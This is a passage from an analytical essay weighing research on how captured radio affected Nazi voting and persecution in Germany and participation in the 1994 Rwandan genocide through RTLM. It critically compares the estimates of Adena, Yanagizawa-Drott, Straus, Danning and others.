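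The main lesson about capture from the German case is that central control of radio, which had kept the Nazis off the air in opposition, also allowed one change of government to give them every station at once. A looser system would have been harder for Hitler to take over, but the Republic would also have found it harder to exclude him from it. The press of the 1520s was not under central control of this kind.

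In March Joseph Goebbels became minister of propaganda. In *Two Speeches on the Tasks of the Reich Ministry for Public Enlightenment* (1933), he described his aim as the spiritual mobilisation of the population. He also arranged for mass production of a cheap radio, the People's Receiver, but he presented it at a radio exhibition in August, too late to affect the March election. Even the least expensive version cost 76 Reichsmark (German History Intersections, *Joseph Goebbels Uses the People's Receiver*), a considerable sum for a poorer household.

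### Radio and the Nazi vote

Adena and colleagues used these changes in content to estimate radio's effect on elections. The Nazis ran in five German parliamentary elections between 1928 and March 1933. The researchers predicted radio signal strength for each locality and date with the same kind of terrain model that Yanagizawa-Drott used in Rwanda. They also had local subscription rates for 1931 to 1933.

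In simplified form, their main equation for the period before Hitler's appointment is

v(i,t) = βr(i,t) + locality effect(i) + election effect(t) + controls + error

where v(i,t) is the Nazi share of the vote in locality i at election t, and r(i,t) is its exposure to radio at that time. The locality effect absorbs everything about a place that did not change over these years, such as its religion or its distance from Berlin. The election effect absorbs whatever moved the whole country, such as rising unemployment. What is left is a comparison of changes: as radio reached more places, did the Nazi vote there grow more slowly than elsewhere? It did, so β was negative for the elections from 1930 to 1932. In March 1933 the relationship reversed, and the Nazis gained more where people could receive the broadcasts.

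Locality effects cannot remove differences between places that appear only during the period. For example, transmitters tended to stand near large cities, so places with good reception might have responded differently to the Depression. To check for such problems, Adena and colleagues ran the comparison across localities without the locality effects and got consistent results. They found no effect of radio on placebo outcomes from before it carried political news. They also asked how strong unmeasured differences between places would have to be, relative to the measured ones, to produce the cross-sectional results alone, and concluded that such a bias was unlikely.

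The reversal in 1933 is evidence against many rival explanations, because they would have to account for the association between radio and Nazi support changing sign within a few months. If areas with radio had supported the Nazis less only because they were more modern, their support should have stayed lower after January.

Adena and colleagues found the same pattern in other measures of political behaviour:

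| Outcome | Politics of the broadcasts | Estimated effect of radio |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the 1929 nationalist referendum | Pro-government | Lower |
| Nazi vote, September 1930 | Pro-government | 4.1 points lower |
| Hindenburg's vote as incumbent, 1932 | Pro-government | Higher |
| Joining the Nazi party before 1933 | Pro-government | None |
| Nazi vote, March 1933 | Pro-Nazi | 2.9 points higher |
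| Joining the Nazi party in 1933 | Pro-Nazi | Higher |

The two figures for votes come from counterfactual calculations. Without radio, the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930 rather than 18.2%, close to the Social Democrats' 24.5%. If radio had stopped in January 1933, they would have won 41.0% that March rather than 43.9%. This 2.9-point difference, after only five weeks of broadcasts, is about a quarter of what they gained between November 1932 and March 1933. By the measure used for Rwanda, the share of the outcome attributable to radio, it accounted for 6.6% of the Nazi vote in March 1933 (2.9/43.9).

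The 1930 estimate looks high given how few people owned a radio. Germany had a little over three million licensed sets in 1930, enough for roughly a fifth of households. If people in those households were as likely as anyone else to favour the Nazis, they would have supplied about 4.5 of the 22.3 points. Losing 4.1 of those points would mean that the broadcasts turned away nine in ten of the potential Nazi voters who heard them. Many people listened in other people's homes, but even if half the electorate heard the programmes, the persuasion rate would be 0.041/(0.5 × 0.223), or 37%, about three times the rate for Fox News. The effect may have been this large because listeners passed the message on or because middle-class radio owners were unusually open to the Nazis, but some of the estimate may reflect other differences between places.

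The estimate for March 1933 is easier to believe. By then about a quarter of households had a radio. With that audience, the broadcasts would have had to win over about 20% of listeners who would not otherwise have voted Nazi, or 10% if half the electorate was listening.

Part of the Nazi gain estimated for radio areas in March could reflect the end of the Republic's hostile broadcasts rather than persuasion by the new ones. On these results, the hostile broadcasts had held down the Nazi vote in those areas since 1930, so some voters might have moved towards the Nazis even if the stations had then gone silent. Who controlled radio mattered either way. If the stations had kept up their hostile coverage until March, the Nazis would presumably have done worse than the 41.0% estimated for no radio at all.

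Hitler's nationalist coalition partners won 8.0% of the vote in March 1933, bringing the government's share to 51.9%. Without the 2.9 points attributed to radio, that share might have been about 49%. But the police were arresting Communist deputies, so the government would still have controlled the chamber. The Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, needed a two-thirds majority in any case, and Hitler got it with the votes of the Catholic Centre Party.

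### Terror, arrests and closed newspapers

Radio was only one of the Nazis' advantages in March 1933. The government banned Communist and Social Democratic newspapers, and Nazi stormtroopers attacked their opponents' meetings. In Prussia, the largest state, thousands of stormtroopers became auxiliary policemen. After the parliament building burned down on 27 February, an emergency decree suspended most civil liberties, and the police arrested the Communist leaders.

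Adena and colleagues compare places with one another, so terror that increased the Nazi vote equally everywhere would not affect their estimate, but terror that was worse where reception was better would bias it. This is quite possible, because large cities tended to have good reception and were also where the left was strong, with newspapers that could be closed and leaders the police could arrest. The locality effects control for a city's usual politics but not for a sudden wave of arrests there. However, violence may have increased the Nazi vote less in cities than in small towns, where opponents were easier to identify, so the direction of the bias is uncertain.

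Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, found signs of intimidation in an earlier campaign. Between the elections of 1928 and 1930, turnout in places Hitler visited fell by about 2.4 percentage points relative to similar places he did not visit. This tended to hurt the Communists, and the Nazis did not gain votes. Selb and Munzert connect the result with organised violence against opponents at Nazi events. The pattern disappeared at later elections, but it shows that vote shares can change without anyone changing their opinions.

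Radio and terror could also have reinforced each other. Listeners who heard about the emergency decree learned that opposing the government had become dangerous, and the newspaper bans made them less likely to read a reply to what they had heard. The 2.9 points therefore measure radio's effect while the government was silencing its critics. The same broadcasts might have achieved less against a free press. Even on this estimate, about three quarters of the Nazis' gain since November came from something other than radio.

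### Goebbels's claims and Hitler's speeches

The belief that radio brought Hitler to power comes in good part from Goebbels. In an edited version of his diary, he wrote that the campaign would now be easy because radio and the press were at the party's disposal. In *The Radio as the Eighth Great Power*, Goebbels (1933) went further and claimed that the Nazis could not have taken power, or used it as they had, without "the radio and the airplane". Adena and colleagues quote the sentence only as far as "the radio". The aeroplane matters because Hitler had used one to reach his rallies during the campaigns of 1932, when his party had little or no access to radio.

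Goebbels gave this speech in August 1933 to open the exhibition that featured the People's Receiver. He was launching an advertising campaign for radio sets and wanted to double the number of listeners, so he had reason to exaggerate. He suggested that future generations might compare radio's influence on the masses to that of the printing press before the Reformation.

His colleague Eugen Hadamovsky, who became director of broadcasting, gave a different account the same year. In a passage quoted by Selb and Munzert, he said that the authorities had denied Hitler the use of radio, banned his newspapers and confiscated his leaflets, leaving him no choice but mass rallies. Hadamovsky was boasting too, about what the party had overcome, but his account fits the years before 1933 better. The Nazi vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932 while others ran the stations. It had fallen to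 33.1% by November, and Hitler became chancellor through negotiations between Papen and Hindenburg. Nazi radio can't have won him the office, though it could help him keep and extend his power afterwards.

The historian Clemens Zimmermann argued in 2006 that Goebbels's claims about the power of his own propaganda had misled later historians into believing in it. Others have taken those claims more seriously, including the American journalist William Shirer, who reported from Berlin in the 1930s. Goebbels's own word cannot settle the matter, because a propagandist benefits from a reputation for irresistible propaganda whether or not he deserves it.

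Selb and Munzert tested another part of that reputation, the belief that Hitler's oratory won elections. They recorded 455 public appearances between March 1927, when Bavaria lifted a ban on his speaking, and March 1933, with a total attendance of at least 4.5 million. Hitler chose where to speak, so the places he visited differed from those he did not. To account for this, they estimated how likely a visit to each county was from the size of its electorate, how close the previous result had been, the distance to an airfield, Goebbels's own appearances and several other factors. They matched each visited county with an unvisited one that had been about equally likely to get a visit, and compared how the vote changed in the two. To reduce spillovers from his speeches, they excluded places close to the visited ones from the comparison group.

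Most of their estimates are gains or losses of no more than 1% of eligible voters, and hardly any differ significantly from zero. Events with larger crowds had no greater effect. The exception is the presidential run-off of April 1932. An emergency decree had limited the campaign to six days, and Hindenburg did not campaign in person. Hitler flew to 21 appearances and gained votes where he spoke. IFLScience's *Hitler's Inflammatory Campaign Speeches Weren't the Deciding Factor in Nazi Party Rise* puts the gain at one to two percentage points. He still lost to Hindenburg by 36.7% to 53%.

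These results count against the idea that Nazi messages were irresistible, but they do not contradict the findings on radio. Before 1933, Hitler's speeches competed with hostile broadcasts, rival parties and a varied press. The speeches clearly helped him in only one election, the run-off, when his opponent was absent and the campaign was too short for much of a reply. Selb and Munzert accept the evidence on radio and conclude that Nazi propaganda took full effect only after the party began to control the state and the media.

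Selb and Munzert's method could also have missed some effects. A rally that made Hitler better known throughout the country would have raised his vote in both visited and unvisited counties. They think this effect was limited before 1933, because the press was fragmented and the Nazis' national newspaper had few readers. The problem is more serious for March 1933, when the stations were broadcasting Hitler's speeches and voters in a county he never visited could hear him at home. Their comparison for that election measures what his physical presence added, but captures little of the broadcasts' effect.

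### From votes to persecution

Adena and colleagues studied persecution as well as votes for the Nazis. From 1928 to 1932, discrimination against Jews was lower in places with radio, although the estimates are imprecise. In 1933 and 1934, it was higher in those places. For the years after the Nazis had consolidated power, the study used three other measures: antisemitic letters to the newspaper *Der Stürmer* from 1935 to 1938, attacks on synagogues during the pogroms of November 1938, and the number of Jews deported to concentration camps before 1942.

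Exposure to radio increased the letters and the deportations, but on average it had no detectable effect on the attacks on synagogues. Adena's summary of the research, *How Did Radio Broadcasting Affect Public Support for the Nazis*, reports strong effects on "anti-Semitic violence", which is too broad a term for these results.

Readers' letters to *Der Stürmer*, a fiercely antisemitic weekly, are good evidence of what ordinary people were willing to do, because no one had to write them. Readers used them to abuse Jews and to expose neighbours who were friendly with Jews or bought from them. Exposure in the paper could ruin someone's livelihood or bring a visit from the police, but writing a letter was not itself violence, and the people who wrote were probably more extreme than most radio listeners.

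Deportation was much closer to killing, since many of the deported died in the camps. Adena and colleagues treat the early deportations as mostly the result of denunciations by ordinary Germans, and if that is right, the number of deportations partly reflects listeners' behaviour. But officials sometimes deported whole communities without waiting for denunciations. In October 1940 they sent about 6,500 Jews from Baden and the Palatinate to camps in France in a single operation, and large transports from German cities to the east began a year later. To the extent that the count includes such transports, it also reflects officials' decisions.

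The estimated average effect of radio on the pogroms, which were open violence, is zero. This may be because of how the Nazis organised them. On the night of 9 November 1938, Goebbels incited party leaders who had gathered in Munich, and they telephoned instructions to their districts. Stormtroopers and party members did most of the burning and wrecking. An attack depended more on the local party than on whether the neighbours owned a radio. The German evidence for amplification is therefore stronger where ordinary people helped the state to persecute than where the party used force directly. It does not include an estimate of how many people died because of the broadcasts.

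### Where the propaganda backfired

The effects varied widely between places. During the Black Death of 1348–50, people in many German towns blamed the Jews for the plague and massacred them, while other towns with Jewish communities had no pogrom. Adena and colleagues used this record, along with the vote for an extreme nationalist party in 1924, as signs of how antisemitic a place had historically been. Nazi radio had its largest effects where antisemitism had been high. It also had more effect where land had been unequally divided in 1895, which they took as a sign of popular discontent. Where antisemitism had been low, radio reduced both deportations and letters to *Der Stürmer*.

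Adena and colleagues suggest that listeners who did not believe the broadcasts concluded that the regime was worse than they had thought. These listeners might then be less willing to cooperate with it, and a few might hide Jews.

They also use the backfire to separate persuasion from coordination. If the broadcasts had changed no one's mind and had only signalled that the authorities would tolerate or reward attacks on Jews, a man who already wanted to denounce his neighbour would have been more likely to do it, while a man who had no wish to would have gone on as before. The effect in a tolerant town could then have been zero but not negative. Since it was negative, they conclude that at least part of radio's effect came from persuading or dissuading listeners.

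This reasoning rules out a simple signal of permission, but not every coordination effect. A listener could learn from the radio how far the government meant to go, and warn his Jewish friends without changing his opinion of them or of the Nazis. Jews could listen too, until the authorities confiscated their sets in September 1939. Some may have left a town sooner because of what they heard, so nobody could deport them from it. Would-be informers could also have learned from how people around them discussed the broadcasts that most of the town disagreed with them.

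The letters to *Der Stürmer* are harder to explain in this way, because an antisemite did not need a Jewish neighbour to write one. The fall in letters is therefore better evidence of dissuasion than the fall in deportations is. But towns that spared their Jews in the fourteenth century may also have differed in trade, wealth or religion, and any of these could have changed how people responded to Nazi radio six hundred years later. The backfire makes it likely that some listeners changed their minds, but it does not show how much of the increase in persecution elsewhere came from new hatred and how much from old hatred that now had official approval.

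Research on a longer period also suggests that existing prejudice mattered. In 2015 the economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth used surveys from 1996 and 2006 to compare antisemitism across generations of Germans. Those who had grown up under the Nazis were much more antisemitic than those born earlier or later, and the difference was greatest in districts that had supported antisemitic parties before 1914. Radio was only one possible influence on this generation, which had also gone through Nazi schools and the Hitler Youth.

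## RTLM and the Rwandan genocide: how much killing the broadcasts added

Of the three cases, only Rwanda has an estimate of how many people a captured medium drew into killing. Yanagizawa-Drott put the number at about 51,000, a tenth of the people local courts prosecuted for violence in the genocide. Researchers who interviewed perpetrators think radio played a smaller part in recruiting them, and one critic of the estimate doubts that maps of radio reception can measure the effect at all.

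### A private station for the hardliners

Belgium ruled Rwanda until 1962, for most of that time through a Tutsi elite. A revolution in 1959 brought Hutu leaders to power, and violence over the following years drove hundreds of thousands of Tutsis into neighbouring countries. In October 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army made up mainly of the refugees' children, invaded from Uganda. President Juvénal Habyarimana, a Hutu, signed a peace agreement with the rebels in August 1993, but on 6 April 1994 someone shot down his plane. Within days Hutu extremists seized the government. Over the next hundred days soldiers, militias and civilians killed at least 500,000 Tutsis, as well as many Hutus who opposed the new government. The killing ended when the RPF won the war in July.

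RTLM went on the air in July 1993. Its founders belonged to Hutu Power, the extremist movement whose militias later did most of the killing, and President Habyarimana was one of the station's strongest backers. Ferdinand Nahimana, a historian who had run the state agency that regulated the media, helped found the station, wrote editorials and gave its journalists scripts to read. RTLM was officially private, but it shared many staff and much equipment with the government's Radio Rwanda. Others applied to open private stations at about the same time, but none succeeded.

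Besides RTLM, Rwandans could listen to Radio Rwanda, the RPF's Radio Muhabura and foreign stations such as the BBC, so the hardliners did not have a monopoly. But RTLM quickly became the most popular station. Its announcers joked, gossiped and played popular music, and many accounts explain its success by this style. Li (2004) is less sure in *Echoes of violence*. He interviewed about 60 farmers and 30 prisoners in Rwanda in 2000, and when he asked open questions about the station's appeal, they almost never mentioned humour or liveliness. People also wanted news. One prisoner remembered that on the morning after the president's death, Radio Rwanda played classical music while RTLM reported what was happening.

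Before April 1994 RTLM's broadcasters warned that the RPF wanted to restore Tutsi rule and undo the revolution of 1959. They blurred the difference between the rebels and Tutsi civilians, used the same dehumanising nickname for both, and accused particular people of helping the enemy. After the president's death they openly called for the extermination of the Tutsis, which they presented as self-defence. They made clear that the authorities would not punish killers and that Hutus who refused to help might count as accomplices of the enemy. They sometimes told listeners where to find victims or read out the number plates of people trying to escape.

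Some of this material drew on habits listeners already had. Noël Hitimana, a popular announcer, had spent years on Radio Rwanda greeting farmers and villages by name at dawn. On RTLM he used the same friendly manner to name people as enemies, and one journalist he named was murdered a few days later. The station usually called killing "work", which reminded people of the unpaid communal labour the government had long required of them.

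### Counting participants village by village

In 2001 Rwanda set up the Gacaca courts, local tribunals to try the hundreds of thousands of people accused of taking part in the genocide. Yanagizawa-Drott used their records for 1,065 of the country's 1,513 villages. Nationally, the courts prosecuted about 77,000 people in a category for organisers, leaders and members of armed groups, and about 432,000 in a category for ordinary civilians who killed or attacked people. He calls the crimes in the first category militia violence and those in the second individual violence. These labels are approximate because, according to Danning, the first category also included people accused of rape or sexual torture.

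The predicted signal covered 18.5% of a village's area on average. About a fifth of the villages had no reception, and only 104 had reception across at least half their area.

Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that going from no RTLM reception to full reception raised the number of participants in a village by 62% to 69%. Few villages had close to full reception, so he also estimated the effect of a typical difference in coverage between villages (one standard deviation, or 22.5 percentage points). An increase of that size raised participation by 12% to 13%. It raised participation in militia violence by 13% to 14% and in individual violence by 10% to 11%, but the estimate for individual violence is statistically weaker.

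RTLM's estimated share of participants is 10% nationally, but it would be about 40% in a village with full reception. The national share is much lower largely because most people lived where the software predicted poor reception or none, so it understates the station's effect on people who could hear it.

Militia violence also rose in villages whose neighbours had reception. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of people with reception within 10 kilometres, or 18 percentage points, went with about 48% more militia participants. Yanagizawa-Drott found no sign of an effect beyond that distance, and no clear spillover for individual violence. The total of 51,000 divides as follows:

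| Type of violence | People prosecuted | Attributed to RTLM | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militia, direct effect | | 6,000 | 7.7% |
| Militia, spillovers | | 16,500 | 21.3% |
| Militia, total | 77,300 | 22,400 | 29.0% |
| Individual | 432,600 | 28,300 | 6.5% |
| All | 509,800 | 50,700 | 9.9% |

The militia category contains only 15% of the people prosecuted but 44% of the 51,000 whose participation is attributed to the radio. Almost a third of the 51,000 are attributed to violence spreading between villages, so much of the result depends on that spread having occurred.

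The total is also imprecise, with a standard deviation of about 21,000 participants across Yanagizawa-Drott's 500 random draws. If the draws followed a bell curve, 95% would fall between roughly 9,000 and 93,000, or 2% and 18% of all participants. This range allows for chance variation in the estimates but not for errors in the court records or in the measure of reception.

Errors in the court records could bias the estimate in either direction. If the broadcasts led to more deaths, fewer witnesses would have survived to accuse anyone, and the records would understate the effect. If people in places with good reception found it easier to bring cases, the records would overstate it. RTLM could not have encouraged prosecutions, since it went off the air in July 1994, but the new Tutsi-led government controlled Radio Rwanda by then, and its broadcasts might have encouraged them.

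Yanagizawa-Drott therefore looked for the same pattern in a survey that did not depend on the courts. In 1999 and 2000, interviewers visited about 2,400 households in 332 villages and asked women how many of their children had died. More had died in villages with better RTLM reception. The relationship appeared only among families who had lived in the village during the genocide, and mainly among sons, whom the killers targeted more often than daughters. The survey counted deaths from all causes and included only surviving mothers, but a bias in the courts could not have produced this result.

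The comparison with Radio Rwanda, whose coverage had no significant effect on prosecutions, is more convincing for militias than for civilians. Radio Rwanda's signal covered 86% of the average village, so reception varied too little for a precise estimate. The margin of error for total violence includes an effect almost as large as RTLM's. Radio Rwanda's estimated effect on militia violence is negative, and even the top of its margin of error is less than half of RTLM's effect.

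### Participants and deaths

Yanagizawa-Drott speculatively estimates, from the number of participants, that the broadcasts caused about 50,000 deaths, a tenth of the lowest common estimate of the genocide's death toll. But deaths may not have risen in proportion to prosecutions, because killers usually attacked in groups, which averaged 116 people in research by the political scientist Scott Straus. A man who joined a crowd that would have killed the same victims without him raised the number of participants but not the number of deaths.

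However, the militias were better armed than civilians and probably did most of the killing, and the estimated effect of radio was greatest for them. If each person in the militia category killed ten times as many people as each civilian participant, the station's share of deaths would be 21% rather than 10%. If the people whom radio drew in killed as many as others in their category, the share would lie between 6.5% and 29% whatever the ratio, or about 33,000 to 145,000 of 500,000 deaths.

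That condition may well be false. People who needed encouragement from the radio may have been more reluctant than other participants and killed fewer people, in which case even 6.5% could be too high. Or the broadcasts may have moved men who went on to lead attacks, in which case it could be too low. The village data don't include how many people each participant killed.

### What the perpetrators said

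Popular accounts give RTLM a far larger role in the genocide than Yanagizawa-Drott does. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations peacekeepers, compared radio in Rwanda to the voice of God, and the journalist Samantha Power wrote that killers often carried a machete in one hand and a radio in the other. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, Straus tested whether the station started the genocide and caused most ordinary perpetrators to take part.

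He first examined RTLM's range. A radio technician testified at the international trial of the station's leaders that one transmitter covered the capital, Kigali, and a few areas beyond, while a weaker one on Mount Muhe served part of the west. If so, people killed Tutsis in large areas where nobody could receive the station. Yanagizawa-Drott relied on information from the government's broadcasting agency, which placed the stronger transmitter on the mountain. Li believes that RTLM could reach almost the whole country from early 1994. These accounts cannot all be right, although a patient listener might have been able to hear a signal that Yanagizawa-Drott's software counted as too weak.

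Straus also compared the station's range with the dates when killing began in about two thirds of Rwanda's 145 communes. Killing began at once in some places and after two weeks or more in others. Because he did not know the exact range, he tried four possibilities, from national coverage to Kigali alone, and none fitted the dates well. The range given in the technician's testimony covered mostly areas where killing began early, but killing also began early in many areas outside it. Straus attributes the differences to politics. Local hardliners organised quickly where the president's party was strong, while moderate officials elsewhere held them back for a time.

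Straus's argument from the content of the broadcasts is weaker. Most of the killing was over by early May, but the most inflammatory surviving broadcasts date from mid-May onwards, when the government was losing the war. He had transcripts of 34 broadcasts, about 34 hours of airtime from a station that operated for a year. Only four definitely came from the first month of the genocide, and he concedes that others may have been lost. With so few recordings from that month, the pattern could easily come from which broadcasts people happened to tape and keep.

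The interviews are better evidence. In 2002 Straus surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators who had confessed, chosen at random in 15 prisons. Asked whether the radio had led them to take part, 85% of the 176 who answered said no. Nobody named the radio as his most important reason for taking part, or as the main cause of the genocide. Most said someone had recruited them face to face, usually an official, a prominent local person or a group of violent men. Many said they had obeyed the authorities, and others mentioned fear of the rebels, threats from other Hutus, revenge or the chance to loot.

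Prisoners don't always know or admit why they acted. Most did not blame the radio, even though doing so would have shifted some of the guilt onto the broadcasters, which makes their denials more believable. But blaming an official who gave orders may have served the same purpose, and a prisoner who said that hate propaganda had moved him would also have been admitting that he shared the hatred.

The survey conflicts with Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate less than it first appears to. If a tenth of participants joined because of RTLM, most perpetrators should answer no. About 26 men, or 15%, said yes, which is somewhat more than the estimate suggests. Men who joined because a militia had arrived from the next village might also say no, even if the militia's leaders had acted on what they heard on the radio. Straus's evidence counts strongly against the claim that RTLM was the main cause of the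 genocide, but it does not show that the effect was smaller than 10%.

Straus concludes that the station had a marginal but real effect. In his sample, the men who said that radio had incited them had committed more violence and were more likely to have led attacks. He cannot tell whether radio made them more violent, because the most violent men may also have been the keenest listeners. But if it did, the proportion of men incited by radio would understate its share of the killing.

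### Reception as a measure of listening

Danning's objection that reception is not the same as listening depends on how Rwandans used their radios. Little research on this predates the genocide, so he relies partly on studies of Zambia and Kenya, where people carried portable radios to the fields, played them in bars and markets, and gathered around a neighbour's set. Rwandans had some of the same habits. Li heard of groups of up to 100 people who listened together outdoors, and of a militiaman named Hakiri who spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio against his ear, then climbed down to tell people the news.

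Rwandans grow many of their crops on slopes, where reception is better than in the valleys. In Danning's example, the village of Vumbi had a signal over about 5% of its area and Kibingo, in the same commune, over 13%. If people in both villages spent their days on high ground, they may have heard RTLM equally often. Danning also finds it suspicious that 34% of households owned a radio when only about 20% of the population had RTLM reception. This point is weaker, because families outside RTLM's range had good reason to own a radio to listen to Radio Rwanda.

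Such errors can inflate or shrink the estimate, depending on their cause. Random errors shrink it. If the software marked villages as covered or uncovered at random, both groups would contain the same mixture of listeners and non-listeners, and a comparison would find no effect however powerful the broadcasts were. Less extreme errors would hide only part of the true difference. Yanagizawa-Drott cites a test of similar software in which about 80% of the variation in predicted signal was accurate. At that accuracy, an estimated effect of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale would correspond to a true effect of about 0.62.

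Yanagizawa-Drott's calculation treats a village as unexposed if the map shows no signal there or nearby. If people from those villages often heard the broadcasts elsewhere, as Danning's evidence about shared and mobile listening suggests, the national total of 51,000 added participants would also be too low for this reason, as long as the relationship between reception and violence is real.

This defence has a limit. Suppose that 60% of people heard RTLM in villages with full reception and 40% in villages with none. The estimated effect of 0.5 would then have come from a difference of only 20 percentage points in listening. Going from no one listening to everyone listening would have an effect of 2.5, which means multiplying the number of participants by about 12, and that is hard to believe. The less listening differed between villages, the more likely it is that those with good reception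 had more violence for some other reason.

Terrain-related errors in the predicted radio signal could bias Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate of how much killing the broadcasts added. In the decades before the genocide, the government encouraged rural families to move to hillsides or valley bottoms, and about three quarters had done so by the early 1990s. Danning suggests that the slope of the land may have influenced both where they settled and how much signal the software predicted. Yanagizawa-Drott allows for each village's altitude, the variation in altitude and the direction the land slopes, but he has no data on where people lived within the village. Nobody knows the direction or size of any resulting bias.

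Measurement error threatens the spillover result more than the direct effect, because errors in measuring a village's own exposure can create a false spillover. Yanagizawa-Drott calculates that, with the accuracy found in the software test, the false spillover would be 0.16, compared with his estimate of 2.04 and its lower limit of 0.53. Doubling the error raises the false spillover to 0.42. By the same formula, it would exceed the lower limit if about half the variation in measured exposure were noise. Errors in the predicted signal are probably not that large, but the difference between signal and actual listening might be.

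However, if the apparent spillover came from people walking to the next village to hear the radio, it should also appear in individual violence, because ordinary farmers would have made the walk as well as militiamen. The estimated spillover in individual violence is close to zero. The margin of error is wide, but the difference favours Yanagizawa-Drott's view that militias spread the violence. Danning suggests that militiamen may have pursued victims named on the air into neighbouring villages. Because the courts prosecuted people where they committed their crimes, some of the spillover would then come from the same men killing over a wider area rather than from new recruits.

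### A test of prediction

Danning also tested whether knowing a village's radio reception helps to predict its violence. He divided the villages in Yanagizawa-Drott's data at random into four groups, fitted the model to three and predicted prosecutions in the fourth. He rotated the groups, repeated this with 100 random divisions, and then did the same without the reception variable. He scored the model by the probability that it would correctly rank two villages by number of participants, so 50% would be no better than guessing.

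| Type of violence | With reception | Without reception |
|---|---|---|
| All | 64.4% | 64.5% |
| Militia | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| Individual | 64.1% | 63.5% |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Danning concludes that reception is most likely too imprecise a measure of listening, though he says the same result could mean that listening had no effect.

Danning's test would probably have given much the same result even if Yanagizawa-Drott were right. Villages differed in violence for many reasons, including population and differences between communes. Yanagizawa-Drott's model explained 65% of the variation in total violence both before and after he added RTLM reception. For militia violence, the figure rose from 54% to 55%. A cause that accounts for a tenth of all participants can leave predictions for individual villages almost unchanged, just as knowing who takes a drug that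 slightly lowers the risk of a heart attack does little to help a doctor predict which patients will have one. The test is good evidence that reception was not a major reason why some villages were more violent than others, but weak evidence about whether the broadcasts had an effect of the size in dispute.

Danning wrote the article while employed by the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education (FIRE), an American organisation that opposes restrictions on speech and so has an interest in the finding. A grant from the John Templeton Foundation paid for his position. That interest is no reason to dismiss the work, since he disclosed the funding, made his data public and acknowledged that much of the earlier research is compatible with Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate.

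It is a reason to read the organisation's summary more carefully than the article. In FIRE's *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that 'hate speech' causes violence*, Danning says that if a model predicts violence as well without including radio reception, reception is unlikely to cause violence. That does not follow, for the reason just given. He also accepts that some RTLM broadcasts helped killers to find victims and would probably count as unlawful incitement even in the United States. He mainly disputes the idea that hateful speech turns ordinary people with no inclination to kill into killers.

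### Results for whole communes

Danning reports two studies by the sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm, who compared communes rather than villages. In 2014 she found that killing began sooner in communes with more RTLM coverage. In 2017 she found no significant relationship between coverage and the level of killing, even after allowing for how many people owned radios. Violence was higher where social cohesion and control were weaker.

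The null result does not directly contradict Yanagizawa-Drott's, because he compared villages within the same commune. A comparison between communes could miss a real effect, since reception was better in the north, where there were fewer Tutsis and the RPF's advance cut the killing short. There are also far fewer communes than villages to compare.

Still, the result casts some doubt on the claim about spillovers. If militias carried violence up to 10 kilometres from villages with reception, much of the extra violence should have stayed within the commune or reached the one next to it, and a comparison of communes should have had a good chance of detecting it. Yanagizawa-Drott's finding would be more secure if it appeared at both the village and commune levels.

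Nyseth Brehm's finding on timing also conflicts with Straus's view that the dates when killing began did not match where RTLM could be heard. The station may have helped hardliners act sooner without changing how many people they eventually killed in each commune. But killing also tended to start early where the president's party was strong. RTLM's main transmitter stood in such a region, so the early start there may have had little to do with the broadcasts.

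### Militias, officials and rumour

Despite their disagreements, these researchers describe the broadcasts as working mostly through militias and local leaders, who then recruited or pressured other people. In Straus's interviews, prominent men and young toughs formed a core group in each community, then went from house to house, or to markets and bars, collecting other Hutu men for searches and roadblocks. Yanagizawa-Drott quotes a killer who remembered that the toughest pressure the organisers put on local men was bringing in enthusiastic reinforcements from neighbouring hills.

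Officials also explained the broadcasts to listeners. Georges Ruggiu, a Belgian announcer with little experience of journalism, spoke on RTLM in French, which most farmers could not understand. A prisoner told Li that mayors and other educated people interpreted his words for the rest. This brought Ruggiu more listeners and gave the officials some of the station's prestige.

Charles Mironko interviewed 100 perpetrators and found that many had not listened to RTLM but had heard its messages from others. Danning, describing this work, writes that the messages alone did not cause these men to kill and that the station probably mattered more in Kigali than in the countryside. Messages could also change as people passed them on. Li repeats a story about a prominent extremist who took pity on some Tutsi children at a roadblock. He told the militiaman there that, according to the radio, France would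 stop arming them if they kept killing children.

A visit from a leader could set off the killing without any help from RTLM. In the commune of Maraba, the killing began almost two weeks after Habyarimana's death, the day after the new president visited, and within four days most of the local Tutsis were dead. Danning points out that RTLM reception there was poor, so the case doesn't show that the broadcasts had no effect elsewhere.

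Much of this looks like coordination rather than persuasion. A broadcast that named a hiding place, or announced that the government wanted Tutsis dead, was useful to men who already hated them. Yanagizawa-Drott also found that militia violence hardly changed as reception rose from low levels, then increased sharply once the signal reached a large part of the village. One would expect such a threshold if people were more willing to act when they knew that many others had heard the same message. But the margins of error are wide, and the same pattern could have appeared if the broadcasts persuaded listeners, who then encouraged one another.

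RTLM could also change what listeners did without persuading them to share its aims. A young Tutsi woman told Li that Hutu neighbours had risked their lives to hide her in their homes for several weeks. The women in these families liked RTLM and followed its advice to loot the property of the dead.

There is also some evidence of persuasion, because the station's effect was weaker where more Hutus had been to school. In communes where the share with some primary education was six percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, full reception had about half as large an effect on total violence. Results for literacy were similar. Yanagizawa-Drott suggests that people who could read had access to more moderate newspapers, which would have given them another account of the crisis. But he could measure education only for whole communes, so other differences between them may explain the result.

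None of these estimates shows what RTLM would have done in a country without militias, a civil war or officials who could call out every man in a village. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II*, commenting on an early version of the statistical study, similarly argued that comparing villages by reception cannot disprove Straus's claim that the broadcasts mattered only in a wider context of violence, because all the villages shared that context. The hardliners who founded RTLM also had armed men in most districts and, from April 1994, controlled the government. The 51,000 participants are an estimate of what the station added to those advantages.

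## Jamming, counter-broadcasts and radio made for peace

In late April 1994, three weeks into the genocide, officials in Washington asked the Pentagon whether it could jam RTLM. Jamming means transmitting on a station's frequency so that listeners cannot make out its programmes. The United States decided against it. Another response to a captured medium is to offer its audience an alternative, and researchers have measured the effects in several places where people heard one. Alternative broadcasts sometimes calmed a conflict, but they could also deepen hostility or lead to more killing.

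### The request to jam RTLM

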